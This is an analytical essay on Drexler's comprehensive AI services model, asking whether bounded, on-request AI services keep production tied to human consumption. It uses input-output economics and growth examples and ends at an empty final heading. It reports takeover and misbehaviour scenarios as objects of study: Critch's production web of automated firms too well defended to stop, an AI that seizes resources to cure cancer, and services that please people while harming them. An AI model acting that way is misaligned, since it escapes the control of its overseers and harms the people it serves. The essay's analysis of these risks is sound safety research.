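# Bounded AI Services and the Risk of an Economy Decoupled from Human Demand

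## What an AI service is, and what it means for an economy to decouple from human demand

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) models advanced AI as comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing set of services that includes the building of new services and in time covers every task a general AI could do. In an economy of such services, work starts when someone asks for it, which seems to tie production to what people want. Other writers describe an economy that decouples from human demand, in which AI-run firms buy from and sell to one another and human customers matter less each year. Whether the services model guards against that outcome depends first on what counts as a service.

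### Services, agents and open-ended agents

A woman pastes a letter in Portuguese into a translation program and reads it in English a few seconds later. The job takes a little computing power and then ends, and the program does nothing more until someone pastes in another text. Now suppose a company tells a second system to run a translation business. This system looks for customers, sets prices, rents computers, buys advertising and decides which languages to add. Its job has no end point, and each month's profit pays for the next month's expansion. Both systems may contain the same language model and translate the letter equally well.

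The first system is a service. Drexler describes translating written text as a "bounded, episodic" task, which ends once the system has taken in the text and produced the translation. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as having limits on its result, resources and time. The definition doesn't limit knowledge, and Drexler argues that a translator could draw on superhuman learning in history or engineering and still be a service. The woman is the requester, meaning the person, firm or public body whose instruction a service carries out. The translation business also has a requester, the company, but the company made its request only once.

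An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions toward a goal. It is an open-ended agent if the goal has no point of completion and no fixed limit on time or resources, as with the translation business. But many agents are bounded. For example, a system told to translate a 900-page repair manual by Friday for at most 50 dollars might plan the order of the chapters, look up the names of parts, send doubtful passages to a second program, check the layout, hand over the file and stop. This system is an agent because it chooses every step, and it is also a service because it delivers a bounded result within fixed limits. Drexler's model includes such systems and treats agents as one class of product that provides services. We therefore learn little about a product's place in the economy from the word "agent", and we also need to know when its work ends and what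 it may spend.

Many arrangements lie between the letter and the business. The program could translate every message that reaches the woman's inbox until she switches it off. It could remember how she likes her grandmother's dialect rendered. It could learn that people who have a contract translated usually want a summary next, and prepare one unasked, on a budget that renews every month. Each of these changes is convenient but loosens a limit. A review of Drexler's report on the blog Bayesian Investor gives clear cases at the two ends. One is software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state. The other is a general-purpose agent built to maximise a company's stock price. Between them, some narrow programs need to keep information between jobs, and once they do, it gets hard to say whether their goals are still narrow. Drexler writes that there is "no bright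 line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. "Service" and "agent" mark points on a scale, and a product can move along that scale over its working life without anyone deciding to build an open-ended agent.

### The two parts of decoupling

Human consumption means the goods and services that people use, whether they or a public body pays for them. Reinvestment is output used to expand production. If *Y* is total output and *C* is human consumption, the consumption share is *C*/*Y*. In the United States, consumer spending alone has stayed near 70% of GDP, a figure that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites to show how far human wants still drive demand. Public schooling adds to that share. An economy decouples from human demand when output keeps growing while the consumption share shrinks toward zero and people lose the power to redirect the rest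 of that output.

Consumption's share of output falls whenever consumption grows more slowly than output, even if nobody becomes poorer. For example, consumption might start at 70% of output and grow by 3% a year while output grows by 20%. After thirty years, output would be about 237 times its starting level and consumption about 2.4 times. Consumption's share would have fallen to about 0.7%, even though, with a constant population, the average person would consume more than twice as much as before.

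People's power to redirect the economy is harder to measure. It is their ability, as owners, customers or voters, to turn a steelworks over to housing or stop the next one from being built if they wanted something else. No ratio in the national accounts shows this, because the accounts record what the economy produced, not what it would have produced under other instructions.

The two parts of decoupling, a low consumption share and a loss of human control, can occur separately. A country's citizens might own its automated firms in equal shares and vote every year to keep 95% of the profits in the business for their grandchildren's sake. The consumption share would be tiny, but only because the citizens chose it, and they could reverse that choice at the next vote. In another country, automated firms might supply every household generously, while no shareholder, court or parliament could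 make them change course. The consumption share would look healthy, but it would last only as long as the firms kept supplying households.

The two losses also make each other worse. Spending is one of the main ways people direct production, so a population that buys 1% of output has little influence as a customer and has to rely on ownership and law. If those also fail, nothing remains to raise its share again.

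### Firms that trade with one another

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes the scenario that AI services are supposed to counter. A battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots, its chief executive with a business-running program and its owners with an automated fund. It ends up making batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials between similar companies. In the simplest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and both expand whether or not anyone else wants either product. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives a fuller version, the "production web", which is driven by competitive pressure to produce and not planned by any single system. Management software spreads because companies without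 it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to supply one another and need no outside input. For a time people get plentiful cheap goods, though even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to stop. After that, less and less of what the firms do benefits humans.

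*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Consulting by RPM, 2016) gives economists' obvious reply to Alexander, which is that robots cannot multiply without human approval if people own the iron ore. Ownership is meant to give people this power, but it protects them only while they can refuse in practice. In Critch's story, the boards keep their seats but lose that ability. Even owners who can still refuse may approve every expansion that an automated adviser proposes, so ownership does not settle what share of output goes to human consumption.

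### From tool AI to gradual disempowerment

The hope of getting the benefits of AI without an open-ended agent predates Drexler's report. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky made the case publicly in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that in his view assumed general AI would be an agent. In the relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he uses Google Maps as his model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user follows it or asks for another.

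Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a set of data *D*. The tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of *A* and the alternatives that also scored well, while the agent executes *A*. He argued that since programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, people should expect general AI to be usable as a tool as well, and that a tool that only reports has no reason to trick anyone. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tools raise similar difficulties of specification and safety. Gwern later argued that agents would outperform tools.

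Karnofsky had distinguished systems that only advise from those that also act. Drexler's 2019 report instead based the distinction on whether a system's task is bounded. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger home and then waits for the next call acts in the world, so it fails Karnofsky's test but passes Drexler's. The services model could therefore include much of the work that people want machines to do, not merely advise on. But a bounded service can act without human review, meaning a person's approval of an output or action before it takes effect, whereas with tool AI a person stands between every plan and its execution. Even for tool AI, Karnofsky expected programmers to stop reviewing particular steps in a tool's data collection once those steps had proved reliable.

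In 2025 a group of papers shifted attention from the single system to society. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, groups their paper with accounts by Krook, Kasirzadeh, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama, and says they all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human power declines. Karnofsky and Drexler had worried mainly about what a powerful AI might do to the people who use it. The 2025 papers raised another possibility, awkward for the services model, that an economy could gradually decouple from human demand even while every system in it does what its requester asked.

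AI products have moved from single answers to long jobs. The Berkeley nonprofit METR rates models by how long the software tasks they can complete take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By November 2026 the figure for recent models had reached about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), who relays a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Performance on checkable tasks may overstate what models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and Naam, in *The Most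 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage far shorter tasks in real work. A week-long job is still bounded, but the system picks the steps and the requester sees mostly the result.

### The chain of conditions

Bounded services do not add up to a bounded economy, for a reason given in Drexler's report. He writes that a service has no use for acquiring resources beyond its task, but that the human organisations and AI agents that employ services may pursue resources aggressively. A firm that wants to grow without limit can use ten million finite translation jobs to do so. Services would prevent decoupling only if several further conditions all held, and modest doubts about each add up. For example, if there were eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 43%. The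 actual conditions are hardly independent, since the pressure that rewards longer instructions also rewards merged systems. This makes it more likely that all of them hold, but also that if one fails, others will fail too.

1. Bounded services must be able to do, in combination, what a general agent could do, and at a competitive cost. Richard Ngo doubted this on his blog, Thinking Complete (2019): powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.
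2. Requests must lead back to human consumption, through however many suppliers. Alexander thought that firms should trace back to human customers in this way, but he worried about a hundred layers of firms, each slightly out of line with the one it serves.
3. Firms and governments, when they are the requesters, must themselves answer to people.
4. Instructions must run out. A standing instruction stays in force and triggers new work without a new human request, so a service that holds one can keep producing after the person who gave it has stopped paying attention.
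5. Services must stay separate. Agglomeration, the merging of services into one system that shares a model, a memory or a goal, could rebuild the general agent out of bounded parts.
6. Competition must leave room for bounded services and for human review, even where a rival would gain speed by dropping them.
7. The demand must come from people. A service that shapes what its users want can answer every request faithfully and still steer production.
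8. Contracts, payment systems and laws must be able to hold a service to its limits when its owner would profit from loosening them.

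## How comprehensive AI services would deliver general capability without a general agent

Drexler spends most of his 2019 report defending the first of these conditions, that bounded services can together do whatever a general agent could do. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Drexler accepts this loop but sees no reason why it has to run inside a single agent. Writers on AI risk after Good mostly imagined it inside one system, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites itself until it surpasses everyone. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler recalled that when people first discussed advanced AI, real systems were rudimentary and they had to extrapolate from human thinking.

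### Automating AI research task by task

The argument in sections 1 and 10 of Drexler's report starts from an assumption his opponents share, that AI will let people automate every human task, a little at a time. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will let people automate it too, and each piece they automate speeds up work on the rest. By 2017 this had begun in a small way. Researchers were using machine learning to find better designs for neural networks and better rules for training them. People still had to decide what range of designs a program should search, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

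None of these pieces requires a general agent. Designing chips, writing tests, inventing training methods and searching for network designs are different jobs, and the people who do them mostly pass results to one another, as programs can too. One program might find a better training method, a second might use it to train a chip designer, and the new chips would make the next search cheaper. The methods and tools improve without any program having to rewrite itself. An agent that did all of this internally would be harder to build, because it would need all the same skills plus the machinery to combine them.

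Drexler points out in section 11 that the takeover story also implies a period when developers have another choice. In that story, a system becomes very good at building AI before it acquires other superhuman skills, such as planning a seizure of power. For a while, then, its developers have a system that excels at building AI but is not yet dangerous. They have trained weaker versions of it and know how to direct it. They could give it ordinary development jobs and inspect the results, without ever letting it redesign itself. They might not have this option for long, since Drexler also warns that automated research could make AI advance surprisingly fast.

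Drexler argues in Section 24 of the report that people would slow this research down if they took part in each step, but that they can set goals and monitor results without delaying it. His argument covers only basic research, such as work on better algorithms. It leaves out the many products that act in the world and that, in his view, need extensive human involvement during development, and such products make up most of an economy.

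### Building a system and using it

People learn as they work, but developers can separate an AI system's learning from its work. The translation program that reads the Portuguese letter can stay the same from one job to the next, while a separate development service collects feedback from many users, then trains, tests and releases a new version. Drexler compares such a program to a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories but might still solve hard problems brilliantly.

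The separation also saves money, as section 16 of the report explains with the example of self-driving cars. If *N* copies of a system pool their experience, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls in proportion to 1/*N*, and so does each copy's share of the training cost. At the time, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If each of those cars drives for one hour, the developer gets 100,000 hours of experience, which would take a single car more than eleven years of driving day and night. Pooling also makes each car less likely to meet a rare error. If the developer corrects an error in every car as soon as one car meets it, any particular car has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the car that meets it.

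A firm therefore has a commercial reason to sell a fixed product and do the learning centrally. Testers can also examine a fixed product properly, because the version they test is the one customers will use. But firms don't have to keep their products fixed, and if customers prefer a translator that adapts to them as it works, a firm has a commercial reason to sell one.

### From a list of services to general capability

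A fixed list of services, however long, falls short of general intelligence because someone can always ask for a task that isn't on it. Drexler solves this by including the development of new services among the services. In section 12 he argues that no single service needs every skill, but meeting every new demand takes a general ability to add skills. In section 13 he writes that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", is in effect equivalent to the G in AGI. This makes the two equal by definition, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something that comprehensive services could not must argue that such a set of services is infeasible or incoherent. In sections 38 and 39 he takes up the practical question of whether separate services can find one another and work together efficiently enough.

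Section 39 describes how a request could reach the right service. Neural networks routinely turn sentences, images or products into vectors, which are lists of tens to thousands of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Developers could train a system to do this for tasks and services together. A new request would become a vector *q*, each service would have a stored vector *k*, and the system would compute the cosine of the angle between them:

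cos θ = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

Unrelated pairs usually score close to 0 and good matches score well above 0, so the request goes to the service with the highest score. For example, a request to mark the buildings in a street photograph would go to a service trained on urban images rather than to a translator. Searching on this scale was already practical when Drexler wrote. One algorithm could find about 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

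He pictures the services as tiles on a floor, with broader services as larger tiles. A request that no tile covers goes to a second layer, where systems can train a new service from examples. If those fail, it goes to a third layer, where research systems search for new network designs, training methods and data. Each layer can handle a wider range of tasks than the one above but is slower and more expensive. The first person with an unusual request has to wait and pay for the training, and the next can use the service that was trained. He says the picture would hold even if something other than vectors worked better for matching tasks to services.

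Routing requests in this way also lets overseers monitor which services a system calls. Section 9 of the report describes a hypothetical system that organises food production. Calls to cooking and delivery services would be unremarkable, but if the system called on services for making nerve poisons, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding anything about the networks inside.

A large job needs several services at once, so it also needs an orchestrator, which splits the job into tasks, assigns them to services and combines the results. Drexler argues in section 38 that human organisations already work this way. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. It would gain little by merging their daily work, and their manager needs only a small part of what each of them knows. He also cites a translation system from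 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. During training, the small networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles. The design let the system's capacity grow about a thousandfold. This is good evidence that division of labour is efficient, but weak evidence about whether services will remain separate products, because all the specialists were parts of one model.

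### Why strong optimisation can narrow a system

Many people assume that the harder developers optimise a system, the more it will be able to do and the more dangerous it will become. In section 8 Drexler argues that for a bounded task the opposite holds. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record, because engineers have fitted each to its purpose. Software works similarly when unused abilities cost memory and computing time. Suppose developers choose the system that scores highest on

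*J* = *V* − *λR* − *μS*

where *V* is the value of the result for the task, *R* is the resources the system uses, *S* is its unintended effects on people, and *λ* and *μ* set how heavily the last two count. In a translation program, the ability to plan lorry routes would raise *R* and leave *V* unchanged. The best translation program therefore lacks it, and the harder developers optimise, the more of this surplus they remove. They can also set *λ* above the real price of computing, simply to keep the program lean.

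The result depends on *V* having a limit, as it does for a single translation. If *V* is a company's future profit, a system scores higher by acquiring any resource that earns more than it costs, and stronger optimisation makes it better at acquiring such resources. Drexler says that bounded objectives and a price on resources are natural conditions for AI services. This is plausible for a translation but less so for the business that sells translations.

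Language models have since contradicted part of Drexler's argument. Section 9 of his 2019 report said that a translation system would reliably lack any skill at guiding vehicles. Developers then found that they could train one large model on almost everything and use it for translation, summaries, medical questions or programming. By 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He now argued that general ability makes focused services easier to create, because developers can adapt one model to many jobs with extra training and written instructions. These methods keep a model on its task imperfectly. The translation system in the 2019 report couldn't run a business because it lacked the skills, whereas a language model that translates may have many of them. It is limited to translation mostly by its instructions and permissions, which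 its owner can change quickly.

### A design service, stage by stage

Section 26 of Drexler's report describes a service for engineering design. The service looks dangerous at first because it has to understand the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people, which are the abilities that worried earlier writers. Drexler breaks the job into stages, which we can illustrate with a town council that wants a footbridge over its river.

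The first stage is a conversation, to which the councillors bring perhaps a spoken description, a rough sketch and a photograph of a bridge they liked elsewhere. The service asks questions and produces an informal description, such as a bridge for walkers and cyclists, low enough to keep the view of the church and high enough for canoes. It can use a model of what people generally approve and disapprove of to bring up wheelchair access even if nobody has mentioned it, but the councillors decide what they want.

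In the second stage, a service turns the informal description into a technical specification that sets the span, load, clearance above the water, budget and permitted materials. This usually takes several exchanges with the councillors. If the budget rules out a bridge without a pillar in the river, for example, the service has to go back to them, and they decide whether to accept the pillar or find more money.

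The third stage takes in the specification and a library of earlier designs. A generator proposes a bridge, a simulator tests it under crowds, wind and floods, and a scoring program rates it against the objectives and constraints, including general ones that nobody wrote down. The cycle then repeats, perhaps many thousands of times, and no person has to take part. The stage produces a short list of designs with their expected costs, performance and risks, and the service stores any new ideas in the library.

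At the last stage, the council receives the short list and a report on how each bridge might fail. Other AI services can screen the designs and compare them with rival proposals. The councillors choose one, ask for changes or drop the project. If they build the bridge, monitors record how it performs, and the developers use the data to upgrade the design service.

None of the components has the task of improving itself or steering the world towards some state. The generator's work ends with a list of bridges. Human review fits the purpose of the service, which is to find out what the client wants and supply it. Drexler adds that this arrangement is no more complicated than a general agent with engineering skills. The agent would have to perform the same steps, but nobody could inspect them.

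Drexler extends the argument to much broader goals in section 28. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give a single system that task. Medical research already consists of many jobs, including devising techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Different services could take over the technical and managerial jobs one by one. The law already requires human oversight of clinical trials, and services could help the overseers by describing what each proposal would mean for patients.

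Both examples have people at either end. Councillors want a bridge and will walk across it, and regulators answer to the public. But the design service would work just as well if a construction company's purchasing program sent the request and a second program approved the result. Drexler allows for this in section 3, noting that in software engineering both the client and the provider of a service may be computational processes. The stages show where a person can make decisions but don't ensure that a person makes them.

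### Why general agents would "offer no compelling value"

In section 12 of the report, Drexler answers the two usual arguments that AGI agents are inevitable. The first is that AI which improves AI will almost unavoidably turn into such an agent. In his account of research, many separate programs improve AI and none of them becomes an agent of this kind. The second argument is that an AGI agent would be so useful that someone is bound to build it. Drexler replies that buyers want particular tasks done, such as driving a car, caring for a patient, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent, and that a service can do each of these. A self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would do the same jobs at greater risk, so he concludes that such agents "offer no compelling value".

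Keeping services separate also lets developers test a vision component or a model of human preferences by itself and then reuse it elsewhere. One service can propose a plan while a second looks for faults in it and a third tries to break it, and these checks still work when all three are far more intelligent than people. Some AGI theorists had argued that several superintelligent agents would reason so alike that they would amount to one, which would make such checks useless. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by giving services different knowledge and different jobs.

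Drexler's claim concerns only agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals, so the wide sale of bounded agents, such as one that translates a repair manual by Friday, doesn't count against it. It also measures value for someone who wants a particular thing done. An investor who wants a fund to grow for as long as possible would find choosing each new task a chore, so a system that chose its own tasks would be worth paying for. Drexler comes close to admitting this in section 14, where he says that people may well build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as maximising money, and that these present "particularly difficult problems".

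### What Drexler predicts, recommends and concedes

In Section 4 of the report, Drexler presents the services model as both a description of AI development and a recommendation for it. He argues that AI already consists of services, that developers are automating their own work piece by piece, and that this path leads to superintelligent services without a sudden break. He also expects such services to arrive, or at least to be available, before AGI agents. He advises developers to stay on this path deliberately and suggests guidelines for doing so. He considers it fortunate that his advice matches his forecast, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow them down. This match also makes the advice depend on the forecast, because if customers came to prefer long-running agents that carry their memory from job to job, developers would have to give up sales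 to follow it.

His largest concession is that a set of services that can build any AI system can also build a dangerous agent, and more easily than anyone could before. Many people want to see AGI out of curiosity or long-standing ambition, so he thinks it likely that someone will build it "unless actively prevented", even though it has no compelling practical value. His hope depends on superintelligent services coming first and on people using them for advice and security in time. The defenders could then have far more resources for intelligence and planning than any new agent.

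Section 14 lists further risks. Services could give criminals and hostile states new powers, and they could disrupt employment, privacy and military security even when nobody intends harm. They could also please people while harming them. A group of linked services might begin to behave like an agent without being designed to, and Drexler calls for more study of how to avoid this. He doesn't discuss an economy of automated firms that trade with one another, but his warning seems to apply there too, since such an economy would be a very large group of linked services.

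### Language models and the later restatements

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Four years later, he thought his general picture of AI development still fit the facts quite well, but he revised several parts of it. In 2019 he had argued that putting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complicated. He accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, by showing how a single system could have very broad abilities. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them despite their reduced value. Models that can imitate all kinds of people could also imitate a malicious agent, and then act as one.

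In 2019 he had stressed that optimisation makes a system leaner. In 2023 he added that people want more of these models as they become more capable, so the number of running copies and their total resource use can rise even while each job uses fewer resources. He also expected selection among competing systems to favour agent-like tendencies over time, possibly quite quickly. This may be his most important addition for the question of decoupling, because selection can change the behaviour of a whole population of services even if no developer intends it.

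Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) draws together two years of his essays. He now describes intelligence as a resource that people apply, not as an entity with plans of its own. His model is how human institutions carry out big projects such as a flight to the Moon. Several teams propose plans, leaders choose among them, units with fixed budgets carry out the parts, and monitors report problems so leaders can revise the plan. AI could generate the competing plans and perform the bounded tasks. People would choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. He grants that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would probably try to gain resources and protect itself. But he thinks such goals come from how people design systems and set tasks, not from intelligence itself.

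In the same essay he says that the industry has moved in the direction he described. Developers increasingly combine several models and tools in one product, orchestration has become central, and the workflows that companies call "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks. He cites Berkeley AI Research, which observed in February 2024 that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. This supports his account of how AI products are built, but it is weaker evidence that they are bounded, because a system with twenty components can pursue an open-ended goal as easily as a system with one. His comparison with institutions has the same weakness, since many large companies try to grow without limit although every employee has a defined job.

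In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, reads the recent essays as showing what people could build, so that they can choose better, rather than as quite a forecast or a set of recommendations. Showing what is possible is a weaker claim than the one in section 4 of the 2019 report, and evidence about what companies actually build has less bearing on it. A commenter on the guide's LessWrong copy complained that the essays consist mostly of vague metaphors and explain no mechanisms. The complaint applies less to the 2019 report, which describes design stages and a method for matching tasks to services.

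Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler touches on at most briefly. He asks when people would still want agents if they had plenty of powerful AI that isn't agentic. He also asks whether the trend towards very large models will leave only a few companies able to compete, and how far that will concentrate economic power. His other questions are how a world with such abilities could go badly wrong, and which actions would most influence the path it takes. The first two matter most for an economy of services. If owners want agents to find new things to do, the lack of "compelling value" for customers won't stop them from building agents. And if three or four companies run most of the services, they will have a large say in which requests get an answer and at what price.

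In the preface to the 2019 report, Drexler suggests that the problem of what advanced AI systems might choose to do is fairly tractable, and that the harder questions concern what people choose to do with them. His safety argument is meant to show that very capable systems can stay within their tasks, but it doesn't show that those tasks will keep serving people.

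## Whether answering requests keeps production tied to human consumption

Drexler's AI services work only on request, and a chain of requests ought to begin with a person who wants something. A family buys bread, so the bakery orders flour, the mill orders grain and the farm orders a tractor. Automating the bakery, the mill and the farm wouldn't change this sequence. Economists trace such chains with the input-output model, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The model partly supports the argument that answering requests keeps production tied to human consumption.

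### Trade between machines

Firms use up part of what an economy produces in order to produce the rest. Let *x* be total output, *A* the inputs that firms use up for each unit of output, and *f* final demand, meaning the output that firms don't use up in this way. Output has to cover both:

*x* = *Ax* + *f*

so that

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*

In an economy with many industries, *x* and *f* are lists with one number per industry. *A* is a table of what each industry needs from every other, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

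Suppose there is only one industry and *A* is 0.5. People want to consume 100 units. Firms use up 50 units to make those 100, another 25 to make the 50, and so on, so total output is 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200. Firms use half of this output themselves, but they make all of it to supply the 100 units people want. If *A* were 0.9, output would be 1,000 and firms would use 90% of it. Heavy trade between machines may just reflect a long supply chain, so it isn't by itself evidence of decoupling.

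The model even seems to rule out Alexander's closed loop, in which one firm makes steel for mining robots and another uses the robots to make steel. Suppose making a tonne of steel uses up half a robot, and making a robot takes 0.8 tonnes of steel. Each tonne produced then uses up 0.4 tonnes and leaves a surplus of 0.6 tonnes. If nobody takes the surplus, final demand is zero, so the equation gives zero output and both firms stand idle. Bounded services would behave the same way, since a steelmaking service without an order would make no steel.

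### Reinvestment as final demand

But the two firms can take the surplus themselves and use it to build a second mill and more robots. National statisticians count such purchases as final demand, because the buyer keeps the mill and doesn't use it up within the year. Leaving foreign trade aside, final demand is the sum of human consumption *c* and reinvestment *i*:

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹(*c* + *i*)

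The equation holds for any mix of consumption and reinvestment. If people consume 100 units and firms reinvest 200, the one-industry economy must produce 600, and two thirds of that output serves expansion. *Endogenizing Capital in the Value-Added Analysis of Trade* points out that conventional input-output models of international trade treat capital as given from outside. They therefore don't explain who decided on the 200 or why. Tracing an order for steel from buyer to buyer might lead to a consumer's purchase or to a firm's decision to grow.

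A made-up example shows how far production can outgrow human consumption. An economy starts with 1,000 units of capital, and its net output each year, after replacing worn-out equipment, equals 30% of its capital. People consume 100 units every year and firms reinvest the rest. In year 0 output is 300 and firms reinvest 200, which raises capital to 1,200. In year 1 output is 360 and firms reinvest 260. Output in year *t* is 100 + 200 × 1.3ᵗ. In a second version, people consume a third of output each year, and capital, output and consumption all grow by 20% a year.

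| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People consume 100 a year** | | | |
| Output | 300 | 2,857 | 38,110 |
| Human consumption | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consumption share | 33% | 3.5% | 0.26% |
| **People consume a third of output** | | | |
| Output | 300 | 1,858 | 11,501 |
| Human consumption | 100 | 619 | 3,834 |
| Consumption share | 33% | 33% | 33% |

After twenty years of the first version, people are no poorer, but they consume only about 1/380 of the economy's output. Every job in that economy may be bounded and requested by somebody. A service builds one mill, or delivers forty robots, and then stops. The requests come mostly from firms that want to grow. The second version has the same technology and services. Its output in year 20 is less than a third as large, yet people consume 38 times as much. The two versions differ only in how much of each year's output goes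 to people, which the definition of a service doesn't determine.

Growth of 30% a year is far faster than any large economy has managed for long, but it is below some estimates for full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables to compute how fast an economy without human workers could reproduce its physical capital if it concentrated on the industries most useful for that purpose. Even with no new technology beyond automation itself, such an economy could double in about a year. Delays in construction would slow it. In a one-sector model from a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, capital produces output at a rate *r*, and all of it becomes new capital after a delay *τ*. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

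*g* = *r* × exp(−*gτ*)

A one-year delay cuts a 30% growth rate to about 24%, and a 100% rate to about 57%. These rates are upper limits for firms that put nearly everything into expansion, and nobody has shown that firms would do this. Twenty years of steady growth is also a strong assumption, of the kind *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises in the gradual scenarios.

Researchers can look for early signs of such a loop. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* traces a dollar spent on a good through the whole supply chain to calculate how much ultimately pays for capital and how much for labour. If capital's share reached 100% for steel, robots and electricity, firms could expand production of all three without paying any wages.

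Growing firms can be each other's customers, and all of them can make a profit while the growth lasts. An economist might object that nobody builds mills forever, because investors pay for a mill expecting customers for its steel, and people save because they mean to spend later. This describes today's economy fairly well, but the objection works only if the owners will one day want to spend the money and will still be able to. Economists and AI researchers have argued since 2025 about whether people would keep that ability.

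### How people could lose their purchasing power

Kulveit and colleagues explained the 70% share of consumer spending in US output by pointing to payments for labour, which have stayed near 60% of US GDP for over a century. Farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply a person with coffee because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI could do the complex jobs too, firms would have little reason to pay wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that households would then lose much of their power as customers without redistribution on a scale that no country has tried.

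People would lose other kinds of influence along with their wages. Workers can strike, or refuse to work in an industry they find repugnant, but neither threat worries an employer who can use machines instead. Firms would also let AI choose investments and suppliers, and shoppers would follow its recommendations, so people's remaining spending might reflect their wishes less closely. The change could speed itself up, because people have less reason to spend years training for a job that a machine may soon do.

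In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer through dividends or a basic income while their share of the economy shrinks. Almost all activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as vast computing centres running calculations of no interest to any human. The first version of the example is a simple case of this. The harsher outcome is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing goods that only people need. The constant 100 in the example leaves out this danger, because it is correct only if people can go on buying the same basket at the same prices while reinvestment grows 190-fold.

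This argument mostly concerns wages, but people can also live on what they own. Rob Wiblin raised that objection in an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's coauthors. If people own and run the AI systems, Wiblin said, all the profits go to people, who should be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others. He imagines a small group of people who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. He doubts that anyone would keep respecting their property rights when they don't produce or decide anything.

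Duvenaud expects the early decades to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods, better services and perhaps luxury apartments. He sees the danger coming later, when the economy has doubled enough times that a basic resource such as land or power becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same acre to run millions of simulated minds. He puts the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but this figure includes sudden losses of control to AI as well as gradual ones. He admits that he can't decisively explain why people couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

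His historical example supports only part of his conclusion. The aristocrats declined relative to manufacturers and their investors, who were also people. For humanity as a whole to decline in the same way, the new wealth would have to belong to AI systems, or to firms that no person controls in practice.

### How owners could keep it

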